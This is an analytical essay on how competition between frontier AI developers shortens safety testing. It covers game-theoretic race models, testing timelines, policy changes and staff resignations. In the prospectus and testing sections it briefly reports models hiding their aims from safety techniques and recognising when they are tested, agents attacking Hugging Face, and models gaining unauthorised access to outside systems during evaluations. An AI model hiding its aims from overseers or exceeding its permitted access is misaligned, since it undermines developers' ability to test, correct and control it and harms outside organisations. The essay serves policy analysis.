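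### Why a rival makes waiting expensive

Suppose a new model will earn $1 billion over its life. If the developer has no rivals, its customers will still be there next month, so a month's delay only postpones the income. At a discount rate of 15%, the delay costs about $12 million. If the developer has rivals and models lose value as fast as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates, a model released a month late earns about 23% less over its life, a loss of $230 million.

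Now suppose that another month of testing would lower the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. The accident would do $20 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $5 billion in compensation and lost business. The extra testing is therefore worth $400 million to society but only $100 million to the developer. Without rivals, the developer would lose only $12 million by waiting, so it runs the tests. With rivals, it would lose $230 million, so it releases the model without the extra testing. Society would lose much less than $230 million from the delay, since many of the customers would buy from a competitor.

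Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the pressures against delay in a model of three developers that share the risk of a catastrophe. The model measures this risk by the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rate of danger over the whole period of development. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that bound all three developers, they would accept another month of delay if it cut this total by at least 0.0025, which would make up for earning their money later. A developer choosing for itself would want a cut of about 0.083, enough to lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. Of this, 0.0025 again makes up for later income, 0.005 arises because the developer counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds, and 0.075 comes from its hope of beating the other two.

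Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model produce an assumed racing speed, so these figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure any real company's incentives. The model also covers the pace of research, not testing, although deciding whether to spend a month on testing involves much the same choice.

Better safety methods would only partly solve the problem. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept to the same pace. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66%.

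The harm to others could be extreme. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so other people would bear nearly all of the damage from such an event.

### Payments that fall due either way

Anthropic's contracts for computing add to the pressure. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. The research brings in little money until it leads to a model that Anthropic can sell. About 80% of revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, so they can switch to a rival soon after it releases something better. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly"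 to meet its commitments. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

In theory, a fixed payment shouldn't affect when a company releases a model, because the company owes the same amount whether the model comes out today or in four weeks. But the payment matters when cash is short. A developer that owes $1 billion a month, takes in $700 million and has $1.5 billion in the bank will run out of money in five months, so it can't wait six months for tests, however useful they are. With $30 billion in the bank, it could keep going for eight years.

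Anthropic is closer to the second case for now. Its cash and the money from its share sale would cover about two years of payments to suppliers even if customers paid nothing. OpenAI relies more on investors, who might be less willing to fund it after a long delay. Fixed costs should therefore put more pressure on OpenAI's release dates than on Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's commitments are very large.

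### A race between two teams

Many later models of AI competition build on a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest

c − s

finishes first, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

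Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its project is now more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when

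s × e/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If µ is 2, differences in capability matter more and reducing safety helps a team less, so both teams choose complete safety.

The result changes if each team knows both teams' capabilities. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. That would give the other team almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, so that its rival can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%, compared with 20% if the lead were 0.8.

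Less enmity would let the leader choose a higher safety level. If e were 0.5, a leader with a 0.3 lead could choose a safety level of 0.6. Its rival could still win with a 30% chance of success, but it would do just as well by letting the leader finish, which has a 60% chance of giving the rival an outcome worth 0.5. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to 1.

The table gives the average chance of disaster from the paper's formulas.

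| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will make a difference. A team that knows neither team's capability could be far ahead or far behind, and then taking fewer precautions would add danger without changing who wins. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and two teams that know they are almost level both have a strong reason to do so. But more information doesn't always raise the risk. In the fourth row, the risk is lower when the teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

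In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Players who fell behind became more likely to choose the unsafe option. But the planned comparison between different levels of risk did not produce the predicted result, and players' attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices. The experiment is also only weak evidence of how a company would behave, because a company's staff could spend weeks debating a release.

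The two-team race is also harsher than today's market because it has one winner and one decision. Real developers share customers, release new models every few months, and can often fix a model after release, so a company that loses a few weeks to testing can catch up with its next model. The pressure would be closer to that in the paper if developers believed the next release would permanently decide who leads.

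### Whether greater danger makes firms careful

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

If that chance is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is unstable because the leader gains by slowing down even when its rival doesn't. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

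In one of their examples, safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm, and a firm's own progress affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's progress does. Under the formulas, two tied firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if both advance only as fast as safety knowledge and about 0.34 if both race, so both would prefer mutual restraint. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that will always race gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races too.

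*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors go ahead at an expected loss, rather than making them wait. The two papers differ mainly over what waiting achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer, including itself. In Tan's model, each company expects its rival to go ahead regardless, so a company that waits faces the same catastrophe and also loses the prize.

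Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything and writes mostly about countries, so the model applies less well to companies that share a market. But a developer in second place may still reason as Tan describes, because pausing does little to reduce the danger if the leader keeps going.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached a different result because the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. Telling developers how close the race is may therefore make them hurry, while showing them that a rival is keeping its safety commitments may let them take their time.

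More money doesn't always increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Adding firms shifts resources towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because firms can put more into both speed and safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026). Above a critical number of competitors, the effect reverses, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A few rich developers could therefore be safer than many poorer ones, even with the same total investment.

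### The race to the top

Competition can also reward companies for being careful. A bank won't keep paying for an AI system that deletes its records. Accidents can bring lawsuits, and skilled researchers can choose to work for a company they trust. If careful companies win customers and staff, others have a reason to copy them.

Amodei calls this a race to the top. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how it works in hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Other developers can also use published safety techniques without having to reinvent them.

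Amodei sees a difficulty in this strategy. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Amodei's account of hiring is believable, but he runs a company that benefits from a reputation for safety. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in a reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. He also argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards AI far more capable than people, which is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best current practices are inadequate. Karpf (2026),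 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself.

A company's legal structure can give it more room to be careful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than directors of an ordinary company can. But the law largely lets them decide how to strike that balance, and customers can still leave during a delay.

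Liability can also discourage companies from releasing AI systems too early. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that following safety regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. But he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. Tan finds that a large enough private penalty would stop competitors from releasing too early. But the penalty has to grow with the size of the catastrophe, and no company could pay for the worst ones.

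### Which effect should be stronger

The developer in the earlier example gained $100 million from another month of testing but lost $230 million by waiting. It would run the tests if a reputation for care brought in more than $130 million of extra profit, or if it had to bear at least $11.5 billion of the accident's $20 billion cost instead of $5 billion. It would also run them if customers switched slowly enough that the delay cost less than the testing gained.

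Competition should therefore lengthen testing when customers can see a fault and suffer from it themselves. A company buying a programming assistant can try several, measure how often each one breaks its software, and drop the worst. Liability works best when investigators can trace the harm to one developer that has enough money to pay. Heavy investment can help, because a company worth $1.5 trillion has a lot to lose from a scandal. Staff may notice problems that customers can't, but they have the most influence when they are hard to replace and rivals would hire them.

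Competition is likely to shorten testing when developers are closely matched and short of cash, customers switch quickly, and the harm would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. For example, a bank can't easily tell whether the AI model it buys would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and the bank would probably not be the victim. The developer would not learn from sales or complaints that it had tested too little.

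Companies also copy a rival's practices more readily when they lose little by doing so. Publishing test results is easy to copy for this reason. A two-month wait is much harder to copy, because a company that doesn't wait can take customers from a rival that does. A developer could therefore publish long system cards and test carefully for faults that annoy its customers, yet still hurry the tests for dangers to everyone else.

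## What developers have done under competitive pressure

AI developers have released models after very short tests, published safety reports late and withdrawn promises. It is harder to show that competition caused this, because a company might also hurry to please investors, or test badly because nobody yet knows how to test well. The evidence for competition as the cause is strong when a company itself names its rivals as the reason for weakening a commitment, or writes a rule that depends on what rivals do. It is moderate when employees blame rivals or when a launch comes just ahead of a competitor's, and weak when it shows only that a company hurried.

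### Testing times

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic dangers into a single week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later put the testing time at nine days and said that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to get ahead of Google. This is moderate evidence that competition shortened safety testing, and it is stronger than most evidence of this kind because the conference explains why OpenAI chose that week.

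In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with a later model, o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

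Testing time hasn't fallen steadily since then. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had about three weeks to test o3 and about four to test GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Those figures cover one outside group, though, and can't be compared directly with the six months for GPT-4.

The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of effort. Ten people testing for 50 days and 50 people testing for ten both put in 500 days of work. But extra people can't make up for all the lost time, because some steps have to happen in order.

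### Late and missing system cards

| Model | Developer | Release | System card or similar document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research | OpenAI | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | August 2025 | 6 weeks |

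Google said that its March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Those explanations may be self-serving, but a late report doesn't prove that testing was late, since a company can finish its tests before writing them up. The delays show that these companies were willing to sell a model before outsiders could check its safety report, but they are weak evidence of the companies' reasons.

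Since January 2026, California's SB 53 law has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it. A company that skipped the report to beat a rival would now face legal risk as well as criticism from researchers.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

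Anthropic had such a clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how it broadened. The original clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the American government to act.

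The reasoning behind these clauses is somewhat persuasive. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second unguarded model adds less harm than the first did. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. The clauses are strong evidence that developers expect rivals to affect their safeguards, but a developer may write one and never use it.

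### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards each time its models became capable of more serious harm. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did, unless it used the policy's escape clause.

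On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such commitment. Anthropic said this was partly because the tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

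Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, it wrote, they had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it expected to need later were more than any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and says that reaching it is "currently not possible".

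Anthropic describes a collective action problem in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

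Williams and Freund mention another reason, the design of the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could have made Anthropic less honest about the risk even though the policy was meant to make it careful.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals that it does not treat as binding and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It kept its existing safeguards and made some new commitments that depend on its position relative to its competitors. The first two rows below apply only to a "highly capable" model, for example one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

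| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
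| A close competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider pausing" if necessary | No commitment |

The last row combines the policy's table with Anthropic's general statement about other situations. It also describes the case where competition would put the most pressure on Anthropic. A promise to delay only while ahead resembles how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' race, where the leader had less room for caution as the lead shrank.

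This is the strongest evidence so far that competition has changed a developer's safety policy. Blaming rivals is more flattering than saying that a pause would cost too much, but the two explanations overlap, since a pause would be so expensive largely because customers could go elsewhere. The policy change isn't evidence that Anthropic has shortened any tests. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for it.

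Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have warned governments convincingly, while a report that the risk is too high but release is still justified would get much less attention. Other companies copied Anthropic's framework and may now weaken their own. But Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company would abandon when it mattered. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciates the honesty, but concludes that Anthropic has largely replaced firm limits with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

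Both views could be right. If Anthropic would never have paused, the old promise gave the public false comfort and removing it does little harm. If there was even a modest chance that Anthropic would have paused, the public lost some protection.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) reported Coxon's claim that both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because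 they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied in his own name. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe.

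David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he said that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that its habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to be as careful as operators of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

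Coxon blamed competition directly, but he trained models and was not in charge of testing them before release. Robinson saw the safety reports firsthand, but his main complaint was about OpenAI's culture and its optimism that it could fix problems as they appeared. A company could have that culture without any rivals. Together the two accounts are moderate evidence that competition matters and somewhat better evidence that people inside these companies feel rushed.

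People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, but other employees have raised concerns too. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The request fits the view that a company can't safely slow down alone, but it doesn't show whether any particular release came too soon.

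### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. But it also warns that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company concedes that its safeguards against misuse are incomplete and that people have got around them before (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

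Testing could become harder and miss faults even if Anthropic allowed more time for it. Its models already do some of its safety research, and they have become better at hiding their aims from some safety techniques. The company says its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", Nolan reported.

Anthropic's prospectus is moderate evidence of its incentives and weak evidence of what it has done. Companies list every risk they can think of because investors may sue over one they left out, so a warning that safety might fall behind doesn't show that it has. The document may also understate how careful the company is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal business. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if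 the whole industry does.

### When developers held back

Competitive pressure hasn't always led developers to release their models widely. Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from wide release in 2026 and used it with partners to find and close security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Selling it to everyone would presumably have brought in more money, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers and preparing to sell shares.

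How much Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos counts against the racing explanation depends on what competitors offered. If nobody else sold a model with similar abilities, Anthropic could hold Mythos back without losing many customers. A restriction that lasted after a rival released an equally capable model would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic also let selected partners use Mythos, so it limited access rather than waiting until the model was completely safe. Some restrictions aren't voluntary. The Next Web reported that in June the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide.

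OpenAI has also delayed releases. In July 2025, it postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, although Chinese developers were releasing such models at the time. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a mistake would have been unusually hard to correct. OpenAI delayed another release over safety concerns in 2026, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). That delay came amid intense public criticism, so OpenAI may have feared another scandal more than falling behind.

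Anthropic also accepted a commercial loss in its dispute with the American government. It refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic's refusal shows that the company will sometimes give up business that a rival could take, although it concerned how customers use a model rather than how long Anthropic tests one.

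### More testing, longer reports and poor grades

Outside checks have increased in some ways. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, which gave each a chance to expose a direct competitor's faults. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company follows its own procedures. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee Anthropic, has also been able to ask for outside review of the company's risk reports.

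Safety documents have become longer too. Anthropic's grew from about 40 pages for Claude 3 in March 2024 to about 120 for Claude 4 in May 2025, and to more than 200 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This growth is evidence against the simple view that competition makes developers do less and less safety work. But some of the extra pages describe dangers that earlier models were too weak to pose, and a developer can do more testing and still fall behind if the number of things worth testing grows faster.

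The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. However, it also found that tests before release often failed to predict how models behaved in use, and that models had become better at recognising when someone was testing them. The report reviews existing research, so it is a better guide to how well tests work than to why a particular company hurried.

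Two non-profits rated AI developers' safety practices in 2025. For its December AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, collected evidence on 35 indicators and had eight independent experts grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, grades in the D range. SaferAI, a French group, scored how well companies manage risk. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and judged them all weak.

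The companies competing hardest for the lead did best in the first of these ratings, which is evidence against the view that racing alone determines how careful a company is. Companies further behind may be taking more risks to catch up, as the race models predict, but they may also have fewer safety staff or care less about safety. Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests carefully but discloses little gets a worse grade than it deserves. Every frontier developer also faces competition, so there is no company free of that pressure to compare the others with.

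### Other reasons for poor testing

Some of these problems would exist even if there were only one developer. Anthropic couldn't tell from its tests whether its models had crossed a biological danger threshold, and another month of testing might not have settled the question. Testing can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still under evaluation, so early release alone can't explain the harm. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies then paused some evaluations while they added more monitoring.

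Competition could still have contributed to those incidents, for instance if the companies rushed to build the test environments. But the remedy would be better containment, and delaying release might not have helped.

Staffing is another possible cause. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's testing speed in 2025, left the company in 2026, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, and the head of ethics. OpenAI had earlier promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, then dissolved that team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web reported that two other safety-related teams have since closed.

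When a team leaves, it takes knowledge with it, and the next model may then get less thorough testing even if the release date stays the same. But competition can contribute to staff shortages. A company may move people to product work because of its rivals, and safety researchers may leave because they dislike the race.

Faster development also shortens the testing of each model. A company that releases one model a year can spend 26 weeks testing it. If it releases six and tests each for four weeks, it does almost as much testing in total, 24 weeks. Four weeks might be adequate if each release is a small update that shares most of its behaviour with the last, but it would be much worse if each one brought new abilities. Frequent testing can also push teams to repeat tests instead of improving them, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months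 to six in 2024.

### Data that would separate the causes

| Main cause | Testing time | What testers find | Release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Shorter when a rival is about to launch | More serious faults come to light after hurried releases | Managers keep or advance the date despite requests for more time |
| Immature tests | Longer tests are no more conclusive | Experts disagree about what the results mean | Delays leave the main question open |
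| Staff shortages | Shorter after departures or when several models need testing at once | Teams leave planned tests undone | Dates slip when the team is overloaded, if managers allow it |
| Faster development | Shorter for all models, whatever rivals are doing | New faults depend on how much each model has changed | Releases become more frequent all year round |

Developers would have to publish both the testing schedule they first planned and the one they followed, including the date testers received a near-final model. Without the plan, an outsider can't tell a quick test from one that was cut short. A log of serious faults would also help if it recorded when testers found each one, when the developer repaired it and whether anyone tested the repair.

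Scheduled industry events offer a fairly good way to check whether competition shortens safety testing. Google chooses the date of its developer conference months ahead, and that date does not depend on whether an OpenAI model is ready. If OpenAI regularly tested models for less time just before the conference than it tested similarly important models at other times, competition would be the most likely reason. A single short test before the conference, such as GPT-4o's, could be a coincidence.

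Even with full data, only a large effect would stand out. Suppose testing times typically vary by about ten days from one model to another for unrelated reasons, and researchers compare 15 launches that came just before a rival's with 15 that didn't. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, its standard error, is

10 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 3.7 days

A difference of less than about a week could then easily be due to chance. A fall from 30 days to 15 would be obvious, but one from 30 to 26 could easily be missed, even though four days can be enough for another round of attempts to break a model's safeguards.

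Individual release decisions may therefore be more informative than averages. A developer could disclose each request its testers made for more time, the concern behind it, and whether managers granted it. If managers usually agreed when no rival launch was near and usually refused when one was, immature tests or a shortage of staff would be unlikely explanations.

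## Whether competing developers can slow down together

A developer that refuses to give its testers another month when a rival is about to launch might grant it if the rival waited too. Whether both would keep to that agreement depends on what each could gain by breaking it.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers each choose either to race or to slow down and give their testers enough time. The table shows one developer's expected profit in billions of dollars, after subtracting its share of the damage from accidents. The figures are invented, and the other developer faces the same ones.

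| This firm's choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 4 |
| Race, when a lead is very valuable | 13 | 6 |
| Race, when a lead is less valuable | 8 | 6 |

When a lead is very valuable, the firm earns more by racing, whether or not its rival slows down. It earns 13 instead of 10 if the rival slows down, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival races. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and earn 6, although both would have earned 10 by slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow down don't solve it, because a firm that fully believed its rival's promise would still earn more by racing.

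The bottom row changes only one number. Racing against a cautious rival now brings in 8 instead of 13, perhaps because customers switch slowly or because the firm has to pay for more of the harm it causes. In this situation, called an assurance game, each firm would slow down if it were sure the other would, but would still race against a rival that raced. Mistrust alone can therefore keep both racing. With these numbers, a firm does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

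An executive who offers to slow down if everyone else does is describing an assurance game, but a firm in a prisoner's dilemma has just as much reason to make that offer, since it gains when its rivals slow down.

### Inspectors, fines and firms that stay out

In the assurance game, an inspector who can confirm that the rival is waiting may be enough to get both firms to wait. This would not work in the dilemma, where a firm would race even with proof that its rival was waiting. In the dilemma, a fine of more than $3 billion for racing would make waiting more profitable whatever the rival did. If the regulator caught only half of the firms that raced, the fine would have to be more than $6 billion.

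Developers release models repeatedly, so they can also punish a rival's cheating by going back to racing. Cheating then brings in an extra $3 billion once and costs $4 billion in every later round. If inspectors expose it after one round, restraint is worth keeping when each round has at least a 43% chance of being followed by another. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, that chance must be at least 65%. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when developers expect the next model to decide the contest permanently.

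A third developer that keeps racing can also undermine an agreement by taking customers from the firms that slow down. In the assurance game, if the outsider took more than $2 billion from each firm, each would earn less by slowing down than the $8 billion it could get by breaking away, and the firms would be back in a dilemma. If the outsider took more than $4 billion from each, they would be better off in the original race. An outsider that is far behind will take fewer customers, so the firms may be able to keep to a short delay even if competition would make them abandon a long one.

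### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

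Anthropic adopted the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. The arrangement resembles bank supervision, where officials sometimes work inside the bank. Developers in an assurance game lack a credible way to promise to wait. The evaluators can make that promise credible, but they can't make waiting profitable. They also do little to reassure Anthropic while its rivals have no similar evaluators.

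Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

### Five principles for a law

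On 30 November, Amodei followed this with five principles for American legislation. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each would affect the decision to release a model.

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on the incentive to release early |
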